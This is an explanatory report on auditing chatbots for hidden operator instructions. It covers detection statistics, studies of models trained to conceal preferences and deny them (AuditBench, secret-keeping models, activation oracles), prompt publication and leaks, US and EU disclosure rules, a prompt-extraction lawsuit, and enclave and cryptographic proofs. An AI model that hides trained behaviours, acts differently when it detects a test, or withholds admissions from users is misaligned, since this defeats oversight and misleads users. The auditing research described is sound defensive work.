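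The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − *p*) is close to *p* when *p* is small. A rule that fires in one conversation in 100 takes about 300 trials to detect, and one that fires in one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

At one conversation per second, 30,000 trials take a little over eight hours. Recognising the rule when it fires is harder. If the auditor notices only a quarter of the affected replies, they need 120,000 trials. The conversations also have to resemble real ones, and an outsider doesn't have the operator's logs to draw them from.

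The same formula limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. An auditor who finds nothing in 30,000 random conversations can be 95% confident that the rule fires in fewer than about one in 10,000. In a product with a million conversations a day, the rule could still fire in almost 100 of them.

An auditor who suspects that a hidden rule concerns a particular subject can ask the system about that subject. If a rule affects 80% of the conversations that mention a lawyer, two such conversations have a 96% chance of triggering it at least once, however rarely customers mention lawyers. The WhatsApp notes, which concern regulators and lawyers, would therefore be easy to test.

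When the instruction tells the bot to leave something out, the auditor also needs a baseline, such as the same model without the operator's prompt. Suppose that model names the data protection authority in 60% of its replies about where to complain, and the deployed bot names it in at most one of 20 conversations. If the bot had the same 60% rate, a result that low would occur in about one of every three million sets of 20 conversations. The auditor could then be confident that something in the operator's set-up suppresses the answer. It might be a rule about regulators or a general rule to mention only the company's own services, and the replies alone may not show which.

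An auditor who knows only the general kind of problem may not find it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Their fixed sets of questions exposed this only when the auditor knew which politician it was, and even then the best set succeeded 17% of the time. A system may also behave differently when it detects a test, so audit messages should look like ordinary traffic, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends.

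### Searching without knowing the subject

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor can find a model's preference without knowing its subject. One system prompt told the model, "If asked what your favorite animal is, always answer owl," and another made it prefer the soft drink Fanta. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, without the prompt, to imitate the prompted model on unrelated material, which moved the preference from the prompt into the copy's weights. They chose a stage of training at which the copy favoured owls when asked about animals but didn't bring them up elsewhere.

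The auditor was Petri, an AI agent that holds many different conversations with a model and looks for suspicious behaviour. Talaei and colleagues told it to look for preferences but did not say which ones. With query access alone, it identified the owl preference in 37% of 30 sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

The auditor then received the suspect model's token probabilities and a copy of the original model. Even when the suspect's text looks normal, its probabilities differ slightly from the original's. The auditor trained a short prefix, similar to a soft prompt but inserted at every layer, to make the original model match the suspect's probabilities on 5,000 ordinary instructions. A short prefix can't reproduce every difference, so it mainly captures the strongest consistent one. With the prefix attached, the original model brought up the preference much more openly, and Petri's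 success rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta.

Larger adapters learned the preference too, but they also learned to conceal it. When Talaei and colleagues trained a full copy of the model in the same way, Petri found the Fanta preference in only 47% of sessions. On another model, Qwen3-4B, the short prefix raised the rates from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

With a success rate of 47%, an auditor who runs one session will probably miss the preference. Running 30 sessions helps less than it seems, because they may raise several suspicions and the auditor won't know which is right. Talaei and colleagues therefore report the share of sessions that succeed, rather than counting a model as caught if any one session does.

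The method might also work on a live system prompt, which changes the model's probabilities in a similar way, but the experiment didn't test this. Talaei and colleagues expect it to work less well on hidden triggers, whose effects may be less consistent from one message to the next. A rule that applies only when someone mentions a lawyer would therefore be harder to find than a general liking for owls.

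### Whether users notice

Operators might argue that customers would complain if a hidden instruction worked against them. In *GenAI Advertising* (later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*), Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice a common kind of hidden instruction, which is to work advertisements into answers. They built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT. Its software guessed each user's interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product and used a hidden prompt to tell the model to mention it subtly.

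The 179 participants believed that they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some used a version without advertisements, some got unlabelled advertisements, and some got advertisements marked by a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. In a session of about half an hour, they did a few short tasks, such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, then answered questions about the chatbot.

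Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than ordinary answers. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and very few clicked on it. Once participants learned about the advertisements, many called them manipulative.

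This chatbot mentioned the chosen product in 433 of its replies to a random sample of 1,000 real user messages, so an auditor who sent six such messages would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one advertisement. It would be harder to recognise that an instruction had caused the mention, since a meal plan can name a brand for innocent reasons. Standard ability tests would hardly help, because the advertising version of GPT-4o mini scored close to the normal version, with 48.4% against 48.2% on a reading test and 62.2% against 64.6% on a general knowledge test.

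The models are old and the sessions were short, so people who use a chatbot every day might become better at spotting advertisements. But an operator could make advertisements harder to spot by including them less often. Users would probably have even more trouble detecting an instruction like WhatsApp's, because it makes the bot leave out a regulator's name rather than add a brand name that they could see.

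### Secrets that a model keeps

An auditor with inspection access can also read a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If an instruction changes a reply, it must change some activations first, so there should be something to find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared tools that read activations with tools that use only text. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

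- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One has learned the user's gender and answers accordingly, but denies knowing it.
- One follows an instruction in its prompt written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and never reveals what it says.

The auditor was a smaller model. It was given the type of secret to look for, a single exchange, and the output of one tool. It had one guess at the secret, or five for the encoded instruction.

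The most successful tools used only text the model generated, not its activations. In one, the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model finish it. In another, the model has to write the user's next message. Both had success rates above 90% on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the second tool works because the training to keep the secret mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant.

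Researchers usually call these black-box tools, but most chat windows don't allow them. For example, a customer can't write the start of a support bot's reply. Some developer interfaces allow this, and an auditor with a copy of the model can always do it. Access to the model can therefore help an auditor even if they never examine its activations.

Two tools that read activations also improved the auditor's guesses, though by less. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if its calculation stopped at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that researchers can label, such as "female gender". Both tools did better when the model was answering ordinary questions that required the secret than when it was asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse a direct request without using the secret, which leaves little to detect.

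Almost no method recovered the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. In an earlier draft of the study, tools that read activations had done much better, but only because the training data contained little except the word game, which biased the activations towards the word. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, which made the test more realistic and much harder.

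### Models that describe activations

Reading activations with these tools takes expertise. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to answer plain-language questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the suspect model with extra training. The auditor runs the suspect model on some text, records its activations, inserts them into the oracle's input and asks a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

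Part of the training used conversations in which a system prompt gave the assistant a personality or a restriction, and the oracle had to answer questions about that prompt. In some examples, the oracle received activations only from the user's message and the assistant's reply, so it had to infer the system prompt from its effect on later text. It also practised answering yes/no questions about texts and predicting the words before or after a passage. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion, which is feasible for an auditor.

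Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the secret-keeping models. The oracle scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool that read activations. On the secret word it scored 21%, compared with 4%. Cywiński and colleagues did much better on the encoded instruction, reaching 90% by having the model finish a piece of text. The oracle is also often wrong, and its answers include no measure of confidence.

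*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also get the right answer merely by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same problem with an earlier version of the technique. If an oracle only reconstructs the input, an auditor who uses it on an obfuscated prompt gets the same jumbled tokens back. The oracle is useful only if it can describe what those tokens make the model do.

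Natural language autoencoders are a newer approach that doesn't require the auditor to ask a question. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Researchers train the two together, which rewards descriptions that preserve information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether such descriptions contain knowledge that a model can't or won't state. In one task, Qwen3-8B read English essays and had to name the writer's native language from nine possibilities. For almost every wording of such questions, it was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. An auditor could therefore learn something from the descriptions that the model would not have said when asked.

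### Comparing the tools on 56 models

In the largest of these comparisons, questioning worked better than reading activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

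| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and write the beginning of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques behind the best results improved on chatting only when a helper model generated many varied inputs. Without the helper, the agent used them too little or too cautiously. Even the chat-only agent had more access than a customer has, because it could write the model's system prompt.

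Tools that used activations helped the agent on some models and hurt it on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools. Pushing a model towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

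Two of the behaviours resemble instructions an operator might write. One was scepticism of AI regulation, which some models showed only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the models that learned this from documents and had the weaker training, the agent discovered it in 1 of 16 runs with only chat access. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 when it could write the beginning of replies with the helper's assistance. The agent identified the subject from the activations, then found the bias by asking about it.

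The models with the other behaviour gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used activations helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, some of them were from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The activation-reading tools had used 50 general prompts. If none came from an Anthropic researcher, the behaviour may never have been triggered, and the activations would have contained little evidence of it.

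Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a regulator who receives ten accusations still has to find out which one is true. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might use the tools better.

### When the secret is in an obfuscated prompt

None of these experiments used a prompt obfuscated as Pape and colleagues or Zhuang and colleagues propose. Sheshadri and colleagues and Talaei and colleagues trained the behaviour into the weights. The encoded instruction comes closest because it was in the prompt and looked like gibberish, but Base64 is so easy to decode that Cywiński and colleagues had to choose an auditor model that couldn't do it. The success rates in these experiments therefore don't show how often an inspector would uncover a rule in a soft prompt. The direct evidence on that still comes from attempts to translate soft prompts into text.

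An inspector's task is easier in one respect when the behaviour comes from a prompt, because the inspector can delete the prompt and run the same model again, whereas an auditor of a retrained model needs a copy from before the training. Karvonen and colleagues had such copies. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and gave the oracle only the difference. The oracle could often identify the subject of the extra training, such as risky financial advice, even when the models were reading unrelated text. An inspector could try the same with activations recorded with and without an obfuscated prompt.

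The choice of test messages would still matter. An instruction about regulators may barely affect the activations when a user asks how to change a profile picture. To find such an instruction, an inspector should record the activations while the system processes messages from users who are locked out, want to complain or mention a lawyer. An auditor with only a chat window would send the same messages.

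## What companies publish and what the rules let reviewers demand

Auditors would need to do less of this investigation if operators published their system prompts or had to hand them over. A few companies publish some of their prompts, and official texts in the United States and the European Union now explicitly mention system prompts.

### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in August 2024. It started with three models and promised to record future changes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*.

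Outsiders can use this archive to follow how the rules change. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the newer prompt has a much longer section on child safety. It also has a new rule that Claude should give users who show signs of disordered eating "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans" about food or exercise. An auditor who has read this rule can write a dozen suitable messages to test whether Claude obeys it. Without the text, an auditor might need thousands of random conversations to trigger it.

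The archive is incomplete, however. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, the version it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on. The archive also doesn't cover the API, where business customers write their own prompts.

Anthropic also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which contain instructions for when and how to use functions such as web search. In May 2025, Willison (2025) compared the published prompt with a leaked copy in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The leaked copy contained the published material followed by long instructions for tools, including 6,471 tokens about search. Some of these instructions were rules about what Claude may tell users, such as "Never apologize or admit to any copyright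 infringement", even if the user accuses it of infringement. An auditor who read only the published text to find instructions about legal liability would have missed this one. Anthropic was still omitting the tool descriptions in April 2026, although Claude listed 23 tools when Willison asked.

xAI started publishing after a scandal. On 14 May 2025 Grok began making statements on X about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts.

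Two months later, the published prompts proved incomplete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July, xAI blamed prompt text that described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that this text never appeared in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the GitHub pages by hand, and Willison suggested automating the updates. Anyone relying on those pages would have missed the instruction xAI blamed, which outsiders learned of because xAI quoted it.

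Willison's two comparisons of published and deployed prompts are useful but informal. If the leaked copy was genuine, the Claude comparison suggests that the published part of the prompt was accurate in May 2025, but it can't show what Anthropic was running a month later.

### What other companies publish

Most large developers published nothing comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), which compares eight companies, lists no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) reports the same for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March 2026 and lists xAI among the companies that do publish. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes its chat prompts, without mentioning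 xAI.

Companies are more open about coding tools. OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent, Codex, are readable, and Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes one that bans talk of goblins, gremlins and raccoons unless they are relevant. In July 2026 xAI released the source code of its coding tool, Grok Build, including its prompts. Willison (2026) noticed that one of them includes an instruction not to reveal the prompt.

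An operator that rents a model may not know the whole prompt, so it could show an auditor everything it wrote without showing everything the model received. In August 2025, Willison used OpenAI's API to ask GPT-5 for the current date. GPT-5 answered correctly although Willison had given it no system prompt, so some hidden text must have contained the date. When Willison added a system prompt asking for replies in French, GPT-5 still gave the correct date, in French.

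Published prompts also omit text that the software adds during a conversation, such as search results or a help page. WhatsApp's hidden notes seem to have reached its bot this way.

### What US agencies must and may request

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because the list uses "or", a vendor might comply without disclosing the prompt.

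The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. In it OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, separates what agencies must request from what they may request. They must ask every vendor for:

- an acceptable use policy;
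- model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test results;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

System prompts are not on that list, but an agency may request them if its planned use calls for more information, for example because the public will use the model. The request can cover "System-level prompts that provide natural language instructions to the model", particularly about how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. An agency may also ask a reseller which controls, such as system prompts, it has added to somebody else's model.

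These requests should concern actions directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. An agency could probably ask about an instruction not to name a regulator, since a bot that followed it might give a misleading answer to a factual question. The agency would have a weaker case for asking about an instruction to promote the vendor's paid plans.

Vought also tells agencies to avoid, "where practicable", requirements that force vendors to disclose sensitive technical data, "such as specific model weights". A vendor would have trouble arguing that this guidance protects a readable prompt, because the executive order lists the system prompt among the things a vendor can disclose and weights among the things agencies should avoid demanding.

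The requirements apply to every request for bids or order for a language model after 11 December 2025, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It doesn't cover national security systems or models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and before extending them at the latest.

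A vendor that ignores the rules could lose its contract. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), advice to contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, doubts that the government will be strict, and objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that agencies can leave existing contracts alone. xAI, for instance, signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, before the memorandum existed. The public also doesn't see what vendors disclose, so an agency's request doesn't directly help outside researchers.

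### What the European Commission can demand

In the European Union, the main source is a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories must describe how they intend such a model to operate, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. They must do this partly by "providing the system prompt".

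This description is part of a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Signatories normally submit the report by the time they put the model on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

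One model can have many system prompts, and the code doesn't specify which a signatory must provide. Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that the code requires the prompts for all of the signatory's own products that use the model. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, contained a rule about non-partisan answers that its API prompt lacked, so the AI Office could misjudge the risk of political manipulation if it saw only one. Chan thinks the code probably doesn't cover prompts written by other companies that build on the model, because the developer can't foresee them. If that is right, the AI Office would receive the prompt for a developer's own chatbot but not the one for a shop's help desk that runs on the same model.

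A submitted prompt can also go out of date. Signatories must update their reports when they have reason to think that a change has seriously weakened their case for accepting the model's risks, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models. A small edit to a prompt might not count as such a change. Chan takes the stricter view that submitted prompts must match those in use. Chan suggests that the AI Office check this by asking signatories, comparing their submissions with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and requesting documents on how signatories prevent unauthorised changes. Extracted prompts can be unreliable, so a mismatch would justify further investigation but would not prove that a submission was false.

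The European Commission also has legal powers over developers that haven't signed the code. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can request a developer's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

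Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A regulation covering how developers must grant access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information came into force eight days later, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that a draft would have let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure.

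Neither article mentions system prompts. Article 91 is broad enough to cover a developer's own prompts if the Commission needs them to assess compliance. But both articles apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, so they would not normally cover an operator that only rents one.

### The trade-secret objection

Operators may refuse to disclose a prompt because they consider it a trade secret. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for doctors, claimed trade secret protection for its prompt in a federal lawsuit in Massachusetts against a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that a Pathway co-founder had tried to trick the tool into revealing the prompt. In one message, the co-founder allegedly asked whether the antibiotic bacitracin is a beta-lactam and then asked for the tool's "pr0mpt". Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking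 Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get access.

US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids obtaining the secret by improper means, such as theft or deception, but allows reverse engineering. A chatbot's operator may instruct the model to keep its prompt secret, but the model may still output the prompt in response to a suitably worded question. A court would have to decide whether asking such a question is closer to deception or to reverse engineering.

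The Pathway case didn't settle this. Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the suit in June 2025, calling it speculation meant to thwart competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025). Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew its suit in October 2025 but kept the right to refile it, and said it would pursue the same allegations against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third, similar suit with Veracity Health soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The Doximity case was still going in late November 2025, when two competitors accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according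 to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

Even if courts come to treat prompts as trade secrets, that would be a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator, which can read them in confidence. The European code already works this way, giving the AI Office the full report and the public at most an edited summary. Operators can reasonably worry that a regulator's copy will leak, which is a reason to handle it securely rather than withhold it. Under confidential review, though, the public has to trust the reviewer's judgment without seeing the text.

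### Whether an obfuscated prompt would count

The American and European provisions on system prompts don't mention the case where an operator runs an obfuscated prompt and gives the reviewer that exact prompt. The answers below are therefore interpretations of the provisions' wording, which a court or regulator might reject.

A US agency that uses the optional list asks for prompts containing "natural language instructions". A soft prompt contains no natural language, so a vendor could claim that it has nothing to disclose. It could even argue that a soft prompt is "sensitive technical data", because it consists of trained numbers, like model weights. But under M-26-04 the agency must obtain enough information to determine whether the model complies, and an unreadable prompt gives it almost none. The agency could insist on the original natural-language prompt or accept the results of bias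 tests instead, though these tests might miss an instruction with a rare trigger.

The executive order permits a vendor's partisan instruction if users can readily see the judgment behind it, but publishing an obfuscated prompt wouldn't let them see it.

The European code is more ambiguous. Its glossary defines a system prompt as the instructions and background material that a model gets before the user's first message. The model receives only the obfuscated prompt, so a signatory could argue that the obfuscated version is the system prompt. However, under Measure 7.1, signatories provide the prompt as part of a description of how they intend the model to operate, and nobody can tell from an array of numbers what a company intends. Chan argues that the description exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safety measures are appropriate. On that view, the obfuscated version alone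 wouldn't be enough, and the original alone might not be either, because it isn't the prompt in use.

The Commission could avoid the ambiguity by using Article 91 to request the original explicitly. A developer that supplied only the obfuscated version would then risk a fine for an incomplete reply. A signatory that said it had deleted the original would have trouble justifying the deletion, because signatories must keep a detailed description of how the model fits into their products for at least ten years after the model's release. Chan thinks this description probably includes the system prompts.

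The experts conducting an evaluation under Article 92, by contrast, would need the obfuscated prompt, because they would be testing the system's behaviour. The original prompt might make the model behave differently, especially in rare cases that the obfuscation method never sampled.

An operator worried about competitors could deploy an obfuscated prompt and give the regulator both versions in confidence. The regulator could read the original and test the obfuscated one, but would still need evidence that the operator was running the obfuscated version it submitted.

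## How an operator could prove that the reviewed prompt is the one in use

A regulator who has read a prompt in confidence has only the operator's word that the live bot uses it. The regulator can compare the bot's replies with those the submitted prompt produces, but this misses any rule that the test questions don't trigger. For stronger evidence, the operator can use cryptography to fix the text in advance and then prove, for each conversation, that the model received that text.

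Researchers are already working on the same problem for models. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. With that proof, an auditor would know whether earlier test results still apply. The evidence should cover the model and the prompt together, because the same prompt can produce different behaviour on another model.

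### Committing to a text

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a text without revealing it. Operators can make one with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 256 bits. Anyone who hashes the same text gets the same bits, and changing one comma changes about half of them. To cheat, an operator would need two prompts with the same hash, a clean one for the auditor and another for customers. The best known general method needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find such a pair, far more than is feasible.

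A plain hash has the same weakness as a hidden password, because anyone can test guesses. If a bot's previous prompt has leaked, a journalist can add likely instructions about regulators to it, hash each version and look for a match. To prevent this, the operator puts a salt, such as 256 random bits, in front of the text and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *s*),

where *H* is the hash function, *r* is the salt, *s* is the prompt and ‖ means that one follows the other. The journalist would now have to guess the salt too. The auditor receives both *r* and *s*.

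The operator needs a new salt for every version of the prompt. If it reused a salt, returning to an earlier prompt would produce the same commitment as before, and everyone could see that it had gone back.

### The review protocol

A review could work like this:

1. The operator publishes *c* in a transparency log, a public list in which anyone can detect a changed or deleted entry.
2. The operator sends *r* and *s* to the auditor in confidence. The auditor hashes them, checks that the result is *c*, and reads the prompt.
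3. If the prompt passes, the auditor signs an approval of *c* and adds it to the log.
4. A user's software sends each message with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The operator returns the reply with evidence that a particular model produced it from that message and a prompt that matches *c*. The evidence includes the nonce, so the operator can't reuse an old reply.
5. The user's software checks the evidence and looks for the auditor's approval of *c*.

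Suppose an operator gets approval for a prompt that doesn't mention regulators, then adds WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend contacting a regulator. The table shows what happens if the operator tries to use the new prompt.

| What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs the new prompt and publishes a new commitment | Users' software finds no approval for that commitment. |
| Runs the new prompt under the old commitment | The evidence fails, because the new prompt doesn't match. |
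| Publishes a new commitment but sends the auditor the old prompt | The auditor's hash doesn't match the published one. |
| Sends the auditor the new prompt | The auditor reads the instruction. |

The log would be useful even to people who never see the text. With such a log, outsiders would have seen three new commitments when xAI changed the "Ask Grok" prompt three times within a week in July 2025. After WhatsApp's notes disappeared from its help pages, an auditor with access to the committed texts could have checked whether the support bot had also stopped receiving the notes.

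Few customers will look at the evidence themselves, so auditors should pose as customers and check it. They also have to treat missing evidence as a failure, or the operator could leave it out whenever it used another prompt.

The evidence in step 4 has to come from hardware that the operator can't easily manipulate, or from a mathematical proof. The operator's own signature would be weak evidence, because the operator might be cheating.

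### Evidence from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or change the program's memory. When the program loads, the hardware hashes its code and settings, then signs this hash, called the measurement, with a key that the owner can't extract. The signed statement is called an attestation. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) lists three checks for anyone who receives an attestation: the signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match an approved value, and the nonce must be fresh.

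Bicakci's design comes close to a prompt review. It is for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications and wants to keep the scoring instructions from applicants. The hardware measures the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the software, and the agency publishes the approved hashes in advance. Each evaluation comes with a signed record that links these measurements to the application and the result. If an applicant appeals, an independent board can check whether the agency used the approved instructions.

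An agency that kept its own list of approved hashes could approve whatever it was running, so Bicakci prefers that an independent body keep the list. Bicakci gives no speed measurements for the design, but reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud already has a confidential service with a public policy specifying the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working system for testing models. The auditor loads encrypted tests into an enclave and the developer loads an encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed score. When a user later talks to the model, another attestation shows that it is the same model that was tested.

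The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores without the enclave, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a graphics processor. Some newer graphics processors support enclaves, and they expect that using them could reduce the overhead to about five times.

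An operator that rents a model can't put the model in an enclave, but it can put its own software there. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this with an AI agent that called GPT-5.1 over the internet. They wanted to prove, without revealing the developer's system prompt, that a public safety filter had checked each reply. The filter and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run in the enclave, and each attestation added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. In simulated attacks, the checks detected every change to the filter, the attestation or the reply.

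In this system, the private prompt enters the enclave after the hardware has measured the program, so the attestation doesn't cover it. For a prompt review, the public part of the software could hash the private prompt and include the hash in the signed statement. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an attestation that signs a hash of the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the output together. But if the model runs outside the enclave, users still have to trust its provider, which can add text to the prompt. OpenAI appeared to add text in Willison's test, where GPT-5 gave the date without being told it.

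The auditor also has to read the measured software, because an attestation identifies the program that started, and that program might accept a different prompt while running. Jin and colleagues recommend that developers load only plain prompts after the measurement, and nothing the enclave could execute, so that the private part can't switch off the filter.

Hardware attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and the security of its chips. Researchers have broken the protection of several kinds of enclave, and an operator that owns the machine has good opportunities to try. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same process on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each checker can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes it harder to pass off a false attestation, but a flaw in any one enclave could expose the secret material.

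Intel's TDX enclaves sign their attestations with keys on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects is weaker than people thought. Anyone who could forge such a signature could produce a false attestation for any prompt.

### Evidence from zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a prompt review, the operator would prove that it knows a prompt *s*, a salt *r* and model weights *W* such that

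*H*(*r* ‖ *s*) = *c*, *W* matches the published commitment *m*, and *M*(*s*, *u*) = *y* when the model uses *W*.

The checker knows *c*, *m*, the user's message *u* and the reply *y*, but not the prompt, the salt or the weights. If the model chooses tokens at random, the statement must also fix the random numbers, or the operator could keep generating replies until it got one it liked.

These proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a simple example in the 1970s. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third, *C*, and each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Computing the product by the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers *v* and test whether *A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*, which takes about 50 million. If *C* is wrong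 and the numbers in *v* are drawn from a large enough range, the test will almost certainly fail. Most of the time spent running a language model goes to multiplications like this. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of the same kind and require the operator to commit to the hidden numbers before the random choices are made.

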